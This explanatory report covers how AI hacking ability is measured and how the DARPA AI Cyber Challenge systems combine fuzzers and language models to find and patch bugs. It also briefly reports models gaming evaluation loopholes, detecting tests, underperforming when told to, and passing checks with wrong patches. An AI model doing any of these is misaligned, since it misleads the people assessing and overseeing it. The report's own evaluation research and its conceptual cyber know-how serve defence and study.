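# Engineered AI hacking systems and what they show about unmeasured model capability

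## How hacking ability is usually measured, and what the tests leave out

Large language models can find security flaws in software and write attacks that exploit them. AI developers, government institutes and outside firms measure this ability, often around the time of a model's release, and the results inform decisions about safeguards. A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out commands such as opening a file or starting a program. This software is called a *harness* (or scaffold), and it also gives the model tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. Most published tests use a fairly simple harness. An *evaluation harness* is the harness used to produce a published score, together with its limits on how much the model may read and write, how many steps it may take and how many attempts it gets.

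Security engineers have put the same kinds of model into much larger, purpose-built security systems. In these *engineered systems*, models work alongside conventional tools, checkers, and programs that coordinate the work. Some are *cyber reasoning systems*, which find, prove and usually patch software vulnerabilities without human help. Teams built these for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Companies sell other engineered systems for penetration testing, which is attacking a client's computers with permission to find weak points. These teams and companies report finding many real vulnerabilities. If published tests miss a good part of what models can do, these systems are a natural place to look for it.

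### From a flaw to an intrusion

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner does not want. For example, a program might reserve 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copy in the name it receives without checking the length. The missing check is the vulnerability, and it can sit in the code for years with no visible effect. A vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about when somebody finds it is called a *zero-day*.

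A *proof of vulnerability* is an input that demonstrably triggers the bug, usually by causing a crash. In this example, a 5,000-character name would work because it overruns the reserved memory. Anyone can check the finding by running the program on that input. *Fuzzing*, an old method that doesn't need a language model, finds such inputs by running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and keeping the ones that crash it. A fuzzer needs a *fuzz target*, a small program that feeds the generated inputs into the code under test.

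An *exploit* is a working attack that turns the vulnerability into something useful to an attacker, such as running code. The 5,000 characters must hold particular bytes in particular places, so that the program jumps to the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Modern software makes this hard, and many crashes never become exploits. For example, many programs randomize their memory addresses each time they start, so the attacker may need a second flaw that reveals those addresses.

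An *intrusion* involves even more steps. The attacker has to find a reachable machine, get in, collect passwords or keys, move to other machines and reach valuable data or controls, preferably before a defender notices.

Figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, give some sense of the drop from reproducing vulnerabilities to exploiting them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own tests, which had the model reproduce 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities. It built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 in the same harness.

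### The usual tests

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking contests. The organizers hide a short secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website, and contestants solve the task by recovering it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists several collections of these tasks, including CyBench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and the NYU CTF Bench, with about 200 from contests between 2016 and 2024. Scoring is easy and unambiguous. But the organizers planted the weakness and made sure that a solution exists, so the tasks leave out searching a large body of code that may contain nothing of interest, which is one of the most tedious parts of real work.

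Tests on known bugs use real vulnerabilities that maintainers have since fixed. Evaluators give the model the old version of the software and ask for a proof of vulnerability or an exploit. ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks, supplies an input that triggers the bug and asks for a full exploit. Its targets are ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In results Siddik collected up to July 2026, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, about 17%. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4% by September. In November, GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5%.

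A model's success at exploiting known bugs depends heavily on how much the evaluators tell it. Siddik cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known vulnerabilities when the prompt included their official descriptions, and 7% when it didn't.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps. Most ranges contain a route that the designers planted. The UK's AI Security Institute built a demanding range called Zero Energy, which models a company network that had passed a security design review. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).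 No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

| Test | What the model starts from | What earns credit | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known V8 vulnerabilities, their patches, vulnerable and fixed builds, debugging tools | Exploit capabilities shown over five attempts per vulnerability | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| ExploitGym | An input that triggers a known vulnerability | A working exploit | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
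| Zero Energy | A simulated company network with no planted route in | Finding and completing an attack path | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts |

The percentages cannot be compared directly across benchmarks because, as Siddik points out, the tasks, the harness and the definition of success all differ. Companies do report results on some of the same tests. Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Even then, two scores on the same test are comparable only if the harness, the budget and the number of attempts match.

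### One run, step by step

ExploitBench is a convenient example because Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes what the model receives. The commands below illustrate a typical run.

The evaluators start a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and place in it a vulnerable build of V8, a fixed build, the patch that fixes the vulnerability and a debugger. They write a prompt with the goal, the rules and the required answer format. The harness sends the model this prompt and a description of the available tools. The main tool is often a shell, a text interface for typing commands to a computer.

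The model replies with a command, such as one to display the patch. The harness runs the command in the container and appends the output to the conversation, which the model reads before issuing its next command. One such exchange is a turn. Over many turns, the model might work out the flaw from the patch, write a short script to trigger it, see a crash, inspect memory in the debugger, and rewrite the script until it controls what happens. In a long run, the conversation can outgrow what the model can read at once. The harness then has to shorten or summarize the earlier part, which may remove a detail the model needs, such as a memory address.

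The run stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. That limit may be a cap on turns or a *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt. OpenAI's standard setting for ExploitBench is 300 turns. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's lead at that setting narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. So the cap can change how models compare as well as each model's score.

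A checking program then scores the answer. For a capture-the-flag task, it compares the submitted string with the correct one. For a proof of vulnerability, it can run the input on both builds and check that only the old one crashes. For an exploit, it needs evidence of control, such as the contents of a file that the attacked program should not have revealed.

Finally, the evaluators repeat the run. Repeated runs are often reported as *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* independent attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds one time in five on every task would score 20% on single attempts and 67% at pass@5. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 20% on both measures, so single-attempt scores can't distinguish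 the two models. A small number of attempts also leaves the true success rate uncertain. For example, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed on 12 out of 12 attempts about 5% of the time.

A reader therefore needs to know the harness, the budget and the number of attempts to interpret a score. AI research papers often omit even simpler details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited evaluations of language models published since 2022, mostly outside security. Only 18.4% of the papers they could check in full gave the date of testing. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% recorded whether it was on. They also cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI developers disclose.

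### A lower bound, and on what

*Elicitation* is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do, through tools, prompts, budget, repeated attempts or training. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it tried several elicitation methods, but that its capability test results are still a lower bound. More prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more capability.

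Let *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that model *m* solves in harness *h* with budget *b*. Define the model's capability on those tasks as the highest value of *S* that any harness and budget could reach. A test measures *S* for only one harness and one budget, so its score is a lower bound on capability. This bound can be close or far off: a model that scores 40% could have a true level of 41% or 95%.

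*Headroom* is how much more capability a model shows than its published assessment recorded when it has a better harness or a larger budget. In the notation above, it is *S*(*m*, *h*′, *b*′) − *S*(*m*, *h*, *b*), where the primes mark the better conditions. Measured headroom is a minimum, because another harness might do better.

There is reason to expect the gap between measured and actual capability to be large at least some of the time. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation had a larger effect than differences between model versions. They also show how small losses could compound. If nine settings each reduce measured performance by 5%, 63% remains, and if each reduces it by 10%, only 39% remains. This calculation assumes the losses are independent, which they concede is a simplification,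 since a strong setting can make up for a weak one. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any cyber test.

Models refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure, but evaluators can calculate the most that refusals could have lowered a score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question biology test, or 90.00% if every refusal counted as a success. In cyber tests, evaluators often avoid refusals by switching the safeguards off, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy. Neither method works for a weak harness. Counting every failure as a possible success would give every model an upper limit of 100%, which doesn't help estimate its ability.

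The bound also holds only for the tasks tested. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Nobody could have derived the second score from the first. Models also do not improve equally at all parts of an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside testing firm Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

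Test scores can also overstate a model's hacking ability. Socket notes OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's earlier exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated its ExploitBench result. If a model succeeds by remembering a published exploit, that is weak evidence of how it would perform on new code. The setup error in Zero Energy raises a similar doubt on a smaller scale. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which raises their scores.

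Models also reportedly distinguish tests from real use more and more, which could lower their scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra was told to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. This shows that it can underperform on request, but it isn't evidence that the model held back in its cyber tests. If a model did hold back, giving it more tools and more turns might not recover the lost performance.

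### Model, machinery or money

If an engineered system finds many vulnerabilities that the same model missed in its published assessment, the difference is not necessarily all unmeasured model ability. The model may have had the ability all along, and the evaluation harness may have failed to bring it out. But the added tools may have found the vulnerabilities, with a fuzzer producing the crashes and the model writing the reports. Or the builders may have made, say, a thousand attempts where the evaluators made five.

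OpenAI's Linux comparison kept the harness fixed and changed the model, which suggests that the model caused the increase from 166 to 948 exploits. Judging an engineered system requires keeping the model fixed and changing the harness instead. The natural baseline is a *plain agent*, a model in a general coding harness with no security-specific components. The *architecture residual* is the engineered system's score minus the plain agent's score with the same model. For example, if the system solves 60 of 100 tasks and the plain agent solves 40 (invented figures), the residual is 20 points.

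Those 20 points are still ambiguous. If the system spent $10,000 and the plain agent $100, the plain agent may have gained some of those points too with the same budget. If the system's fuzzers would have solved 30 of the 60 tasks without the model, half of the total score didn't require the model, whatever the residual. This is also a problem for the definition of capability given above, which takes the best result over every possible harness, because some harnesses contain tools that solve the task alone. To separate the three explanations, evaluators would need to run the plain agent with the system's budget and run the system's conventional tools without the model.

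## How the AI Cyber Challenge systems find and patch bugs

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. Over about 143 hours, the finalists' cyber reasoning systems worked through 53 real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organizers had planted most of the vulnerabilities, modeling them on past bugs. Correct patches earned the most points and proofs of vulnerability earned fewer, but both earned more if submitted early. Teams lost points for wrong or duplicate patches.

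Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared the seven designs using each team's submitted code. Some of the authors had competed, including members of the winning team, but at least two security experts reviewed each codebase. Earlier comparisons relied on interviews because the teams had not yet released their code. All seven teams are now publishing their code, according to the archive of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC).

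Every project came packaged for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so it already had fuzz targets and build scripts. This spared the systems some difficult preparation. In "full" tasks, the bug could be anywhere in the code, and a system had 12 hours to find it. In "delta" tasks, the system also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find a bug that the change had introduced.

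### One bug, from arrival to patch

When a project arrives, Atlantis, the winning system, starts a manager program that compiles the code, identifies its fuzz targets, and then sets a budget based on the money left and the number of projects still to come (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*). Atlantis needs several builds of the same code. Some record which lines of code run, known as *coverage*, and others support particular analysis tools. The builds used for finding bugs contain *sanitizers*, added checks that stop the program when it makes an error such as reading memory it shouldn't. Without a sanitizer, a program might write one byte past the end of a buffer and keep running. The number of builds grows quickly. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that their system compiled each of the 17 fuzz targets in a project called dropbear with three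 sanitizers, which made more than 50 programs to run.

Fuzzing starts as soon as the builds are ready. A fuzzer alters inputs it already has and keeps the ones that reach new code, so a good starting collection helps. Five teams had gathered inputs beforehand from public bug databases and code repositories. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) describes how the team behind BugBuster sorted its collection by file type. If a project is new to the system, a model reads the fuzz target and picks the file types that fit.

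Six teams also had models write starting inputs for the fuzzers. The model usually worked out the format the fuzz target expected, then wrote a Python script to produce files in that format. This is easier than writing, for example, a valid ZIP file byte by byte. When the fuzzers stopped making progress, four of the systems had a model look at code that no input had reached and write an input to reach it.

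Other components search for suspicious code without running it, which is called *static analysis*. RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, uses a conventional tool called Infer and has models read the code in pieces. Both methods raise many false alarms. Theori (2025) puts Infer's false-positive rate at around 99.9% in its setup. A model first rates each report as likely or unlikely to be a real bug, for about $0.001 per report. An agent then examines the top 20%, for about $0.50 each, unless it reaches a spending cap first. For 10,000 reports, the rating would cost $10 and examining the top 20% would cost $1,000, compared with $5,000 to examine them all.

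Systems earn credit for proving a bug only when they have an input that triggers it. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell divide the search for that input between two agents. One finds an input that reaches the suspect code, and the other adjusts it until the bug occurs. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) includes a log of RoboDuck's search for an input that would trigger a bug in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program of about 500,000 lines. The agent started from a terse warning from Infer about a possible integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. A helper agent answered questions about the code and identified a fuzz target that could reach the suspected overflow. Another supplied a function for packing data into the format that the target reads.

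The agent's early attempts didn't reach the suspect code. A helper with a debugger found that the program was rejecting the input at an early format check, and explained how to fix the input. After 40 minutes and about $4.25 in model fees, the agent had an input that triggered the bug. Theori's fuzzers had run for many hours on many cores without finding this bug. But Theori chose this log from over a hundred gigabytes of logs, and reports that RoboDuck had noticed the same bug in several other runs and rarely triggered it.

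Once an input crashes the program, the system has to confirm the crash. Atlantis's manager runs the input again in a copy of the organizers' environment. For a delta task, it also tries the input on the older code and discards it if that version crashes too. Because fuzzers can trigger the same bug many times, the manager then checks for duplicates by comparing *stack traces*, the lists of functions that were active when the program crashed. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory during the final, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

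Stack traces don't always show whether two crashes come from the same bug. One bug may produce different traces if the program reaches it by different routes. Conversely, systems that compared only function names treated five separate bugs in one function of the shadowsocks project as the same bug. FuzzingBrain shows pairs of crash reports to three models, which decide by majority vote whether the bug is the same. The BugBuster team also tried using a model, but it sometimes merged unrelated bugs, so the team went back to simply comparing crash locations and error types.

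A patching agent receives the crash report and tools for searching the code. In four of the systems, this agent or another one works out the root cause before any agent writes a fix. The system compiles the patched program, reruns the proof to check that the crash is gone, and in most cases runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. The system submits each passing patch to the organizers, linked to the proof it resolves.

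### Patches that pass the checks but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug. For example, it might remove the feature that contained the bug, and the project's tests might still pass. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which covers Atlantis's patching system, calls a patch *plausible* if it passes the automatic checks, whether or not it is correct.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often plausible patches are wrong. They gave two simple agents the crash report and a proof for each of the 63 planted bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, produced plausible patches for 53 bugs, and human experts rejected 20 of them (38%). MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis, produced plausible patches for 57, and the experts rejected 26 (46%). These results are the nearest thing in the competition data to a plain-agent baseline, but they cover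 only patching, not finding bugs.

In the final, Atlantis had 16% of its patches rejected and Buttercup had 21%. Extra checks may explain part of the improvement. The more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs of the same bug, fuzzed the patched program, or had a model review its failed attempts. The comparison is not entirely fair to the simple agents, because they attempted all 63 bugs, while the systems generally patched only the ones they had triggered.

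Patches also help the systems recognize duplicates. If a patch for one crash prevents another, both crashes probably have the same cause. Before Atlantis requests a new patch, it tests the new crash against its existing patches. This method can wrongly group unrelated bugs if one broad patch fixes several of them.

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted patches for bugs they had never triggered, because some bugs are easy to spot in the code but hard to reach with an input. The teams lost points for wrong guesses, so they limited the number of these patches and submitted them late. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

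### Two ways of finding bugs

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two pipelines for finding bugs. In the *fuzzing pipeline*, fuzzers find the crashes, and models help by writing inputs and suggesting where to explore. In the *model-led pipeline*, models and static analysis choose the suspect code, and a model writes the input that should trigger the bug. Five systems ran both pipelines, while BugBuster and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing for their proofs.

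A fuzzer can try a huge number of inputs using little compute and no understanding of the code. But random changes are very unlikely to produce a spreadsheet with the right internal structure, or text that matches a required pattern after decoding. A model can read the code that makes these checks and write an input that passes them, but models are slower and make small mistakes in exact values. Both pipelines failed on bugs in curl, a data-transfer program, that required inputs to go through several encryption or encoding steps.

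The five systems with both pipelines gave the models' inputs to the fuzzers, including those that failed to cause a crash. A failed input may be only a byte or two away from causing one, as lkmidas notes, and a fuzzer can find the missing change by trial and error. Theori saw its fuzzers use such inputs to crash a program before the agent did. FuzzingBrain keeps these inputs in a shared folder and deletes anything older than ten minutes so the folder doesn't fill up.

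Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also pass information from their fuzzers to their models. The fuzzers report which parts of the code they have reached, so the models can focus on the rest. If a fuzzer reaches suspect code without triggering the bug, it can pass on the input that got there, so the agent only has to work out how to trigger it.

This exchange makes it hard to tell which component found a bug. A fuzzer may record a crash from a slightly altered version of a file the model wrote, or an agent may succeed because a fuzzer had already come close to triggering the bug. Counting the crashes each component reported would therefore be a poor measure of how much the model contributed.

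### Seven designs

Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the principle that a technique is worth including if it finds something the others miss. It has separate bug-finding modules for C and Java, and a third that handles both. The C module runs three fuzzing engines in parallel because each does better on different programs. Atlantis was the only finalist to use concolic execution, which records the conditions an input must meet to follow a certain path through the program, then solves them mathematically.

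Atlantis has eight patching agents, including two existing open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes a main machine that sends each bug to four others, where the agents take turns. Atlantis accepts the first plausible patch it gets, so the developers put the agents most likely to produce correct patches first. Otherwise, a fast agent that simply deleted the faulty function could beat a better one. The team also trained a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, to choose which code the patching agents should read.

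Buttercup, by the security firm Trail of Bits, runs fixed workflows that use language models only at certain steps. A slide in Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) reads, "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" In the patching workflow, one agent finds the cause of the bug, another plans the fix, another writes it, and another reviews any failures. The patching code is under 6,000 lines of Python, and its preferred model was GPT-4.1, a mid-tier model. Buttercup came second without the most expensive reasoning models, which suggests that breaking a problem into small steps can partly make up for a weaker model. However, this evidence is limited because outages held back some of its rivals.

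RoboDuck gives its agents much more freedom to decide what to do, but less direct access to the computer. They use purpose-built tools instead of a general shell. The agent that writes proofs can't read the source code, so it asks a helper agent about it. Theori explains in a post on agent design that this keeps the main conversation short and focused. RoboDuck runs three copies of the proof-writing agent on different models and stops the other two when one succeeds. Theori claimed that no other team had models write proofs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents that do this in five of the seven systems.

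FuzzingBrain has 23 fairly simple strategies, ten for proving that bugs exist and 13 for patching them. Models wrote over 90% of its code. Its most basic strategy closely resembles a run in an evaluation harness. The prompt contains a code change and a fuzz target, and the model replies with a Python script that creates an input. FuzzingBrain runs the program on that input and sends the model the output and the lines of code that ran. By default, it switches to another model after five failures. More advanced strategies produce five inputs at a time, suggest specific types of bug, or provide possible routes to the suspect code. FuzzingBrain ran these strategies in parallel on about 100 virtual machines, each with 32 to 192 processor cores.

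Artiphishell, by the hacking team Shellphish, has 53 components, and the team had to write its own platform to coordinate them. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which is based on interviews, highlights a component called Grammar Guy. Grammar Guy has a model write rules for valid inputs, checks which code the resulting inputs reach, and revises the rules to reach more. Models also add notes to the program that specify which internal changes the fuzzer should count as progress.

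BugBuster, by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, is mostly a conventional fuzzing system that uses models mainly to write starting inputs and patches. The team chose stability over novelty, and lkmidas admits that its members hadn't expected a model-first system to work. Lacrosse is an updated version of a system built almost ten years earlier. Its central Lisp program assigns work to 300 to 500 fuzzing agents, and several models vote on some decisions.

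### People, models and money

The systems took up to two years to build. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare for the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025). Teams also received up to $525,000 each in credits. For development, they got $100,000 in cloud credits and $150,000 in model credits. They got another $140,000 in credits over three practice rounds and $135,000 for the final ($85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models).

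Trail of Bits says the seven systems together took "thousands of hours" of work, which must be a considerable understatement. BugBuster alone took roughly 25,000 hours in the final stage, when about 15 people worked on it full time for around ten months.

| System | Team | People known to have worked on it | Cloud spending in the final | Model spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 46 authors of its technical report | $73,900 | $29,400 |
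| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 14 named in its presentation | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 2 employees at the semifinal stage | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 8 authors of its paper | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | Number unknown | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | About 15 full time, plus hired programmers | $38,700 | $1,100 |
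| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Number unknown | $7,100 | $600 |

These headcounts are not equivalent, since an author or named contributor may have worked on a system only briefly. Theori committed two employees early on, according to its *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*. Shellphish drew its graduate and undergraduate members from three universities, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*.

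About 78% of the money spent in the final went to cloud machines rather than models. BugBuster used barely 2% of its model credits. The teams mostly used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which accounted for about 94% of model spending. FuzzingBrain used Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models, all released by mid-2025, are much older than the ones behind the late-2026 test scores.

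A lot of the engineering went into keeping the systems running. Team Atlanta writes in its post on the final that the competition demanded "extreme engineering reliability." Buttercup had processed three of 18 challenges in the second practice round when a long filename crashed it. BugBuster's fuzzers stalled when their collection of inputs became too large to compress, and its checker couldn't keep up with the crashes. In the final, the compiled files for Wireshark, a network analysis program, took up about a terabyte and may have brought down two of the leading systems. Evaluators who prepare one target at a time could leave out much of this engineering, so a system's size is a poor guide to how much extra ability it draws from the model.

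### Compared with an evaluation run

In the ExploitBench run described earlier, the model could use its shell to write a fuzzer or make more builds, but this would use up some of its 300 turns. The systems in the competition had these tools from the start.

The evaluation run is a poorer setup in some ways, but the patch supplied with each vulnerability shows the model roughly where the flaw is, more directly than even a delta task does. The final task is also harder, because ExploitBench gives credit for exploit capabilities, while the competition required only a crash and a patch.

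Five attempts of 300 turns allow at most 1,500 model replies per vulnerability, while Atlantis made about 696,500 model requests in the final, or roughly 13,000 per project. The Atlantis figures include requests for patching and other tasks.

| Component | ExploitBench run | Cyber reasoning systems |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working exploit | An input that triggers a bug, and a patch |
| Clues about the bug | The patch that fixes it | A recent code change or none; static analysis and models suggest suspects |
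| Builds | One vulnerable, one fixed | Many, including builds with sanitizers and coverage recording |
| Starting inputs | None listed | Collections from past bugs and model-written scripts |
| Fuzzing | Only if the model sets it up | Runs throughout the task on many machines |
| Feedback after a failure | Program output and debugger | In several systems, also the code reached and possible routes to the bug |
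| Models | One | Usually several, which may compete, vote or replace one another |
| Memory | One conversation, shortened if it gets too long | Often separate conversations for helper agents, plus shared databases and files |
| Checking | A scoring program checks the answer; the model can run its own tests | Automatic checks on each attempt, with errors returned to the model |
| Duplicate removal | Not needed | Compares crash locations, stack traces and the effects of patches |
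| Patch writing and testing | Not required | One or more patching agents, with repeated builds and tests |
| Limits | 300 turns per attempt, five attempts | 6 or 12 hours per project; Atlantis planned for 3,000 or 1,500 processor cores respectively |

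## What the AI Cyber Challenge final measured, and what fuzzing alone would have found

The final ranked the seven systems and counted the bugs they found and fixed. DARPA designed the scoring to reward systems that would be useful to software maintainers, not to measure the language models inside them. Later experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the models' contribution, because they show which bugs an ordinary fuzzer finds without a model.

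### What counted as a bug

DARPA scheduled the scored round to open in late June 2025 and announced the winners on August 8. Some of the 53 projects shared a codebase. Curl appeared five times, each time with a different change to its code. Five projects had no fuzz targets, so DARPA left them out of the scoring. The other 48 came from 24 repositories and contained 63 planted bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Sixteen of the 48 were full tasks and 32 were delta tasks.

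DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied fuzz targets. Real software can also have serious flaws that cause no crash, such as a login check that accepts the wrong user, or that are in code no fuzz target reaches. Competitors received the fuzz targets and build scripts ready-made, so the final didn't test whether a system could start from a bare repository.

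A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Systems could also link a proof to the patch for the same bug, which added half of their combined value. A system that immediately proved and patched a bug and linked the two therefore earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. A wrong link lost the system as many points as a correct one would have earned.

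DARPA also sent the systems 13 static-analysis warnings, each worth up to one point to a system that correctly judged whether it was true. Eight were true, and these showed roughly where a planted bug was.

The scoring formula then multiplied each project's total by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Repeated proofs of the same bug did not affect *r*, but redundant patches lowered it.

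To earn points, a patch had to compile and pass the project's tests. It also had to prevent crashes from every input that any team or the organizers had for that bug, not just its own team's input.

Most of the planted bugs were based on old ones but were not copies, so that models could not find them from memorized training data alone. The rules also banned teams from comparing a project with its public version, which would have exposed the planted code.

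*AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer, describes the bugs that the organizers added to curl. The organizers invented three network protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl", and gave each a similar null-pointer bug, in which the program crashes because it tries to use memory address zero. Another bug copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The maintainer found the bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many tools could now find them, but had not looked closely at the other projects.

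Yet no system triggered two of the three null-pointer bugs, the curl bugs mentioned earlier, which need an input that has gone through several encryption or encoding steps. A person or a model can notice such bugs by reading the code, but the competition gave discovery points only for a crash. The discovery scores may therefore understate how many bugs the systems could spot.

### Conflicting totals

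Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted bugs (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The counts of bugs found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA gave no reason for the change in the note, but 63 matches the number of planted bugs that Zhang and colleagues list in the scored projects, so it is the better total to use.

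The same article mistakenly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 68% of all planted bugs and 80% of the 54 they found.

Zhang and colleagues count 24 repositories for the scored projects, while Carney counts 28 because he includes the five unscored projects, four of which came from codebases that no other project used. Trail of Bits counts 23 for the scored projects.

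The number of zero-days is less certain. Carney announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, while the disclosure process was still under way. The maintainers of systemd, which manages services on Linux, had found and patched one of them at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm handling disclosure reproduced 27. None of these sources explains the differences. Further checking after the announcement probably accounts for much of the increase, and different ways of merging duplicates could account for the rest.

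| | At the announcement | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 70 | 63 |
| Planted bugs found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted bugs patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Zero-days found | 18 | 25 (Zhang and colleagues) or 27 (Woeste) |
| Zero-days patched | 11 | 12 |

The zero-days are real bugs, but not all matter for security. In at least ten of the 15 Java cases, the program ran out of memory or stack space, which usually lets an attacker only crash it. Woeste notes that the maintainers don't treat some of the findings as security problems. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, but the project's maintainers hadn't fixed it.

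DARPA contrasts the final with the 2024 semifinal, where teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%. Models and systems improved in that year, but the two rounds also used different bugs. The semifinal used only five repositories, and teams had to prove a bug before they could earn points for patching it.

### The fuzzing runs

Zhang and colleagues ran a parallel fuzzer from Atlantis's successor project, without any language model, on only the fuzz targets that could reach planted bugs. Each run used 16 processor cores and the standard OSS-Fuzz setup, and lasted up to six hours. They ran each target three times and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The experiment took 8,906 processor-hours.

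| Language | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the competition systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found 54% of the planted bugs. The seven competition systems together found 54 bugs. The fuzzer could not find 22 of these but could find the other 32, so about three-fifths of the bugs the systems found could be found without a language model. By subtraction, the fuzzer also found two bugs that all seven systems missed.

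The high success rate in C is partly deliberate. Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd contain 21 of the 40 C bugs, and the organizers made most of those 21 easy to find because they wanted to test patching and duplicate removal. Fuzzing would probably do much worse on bugs that are still undiscovered in these projects, because OSS-Fuzz fuzzes them continuously and should have caught the easy ones.

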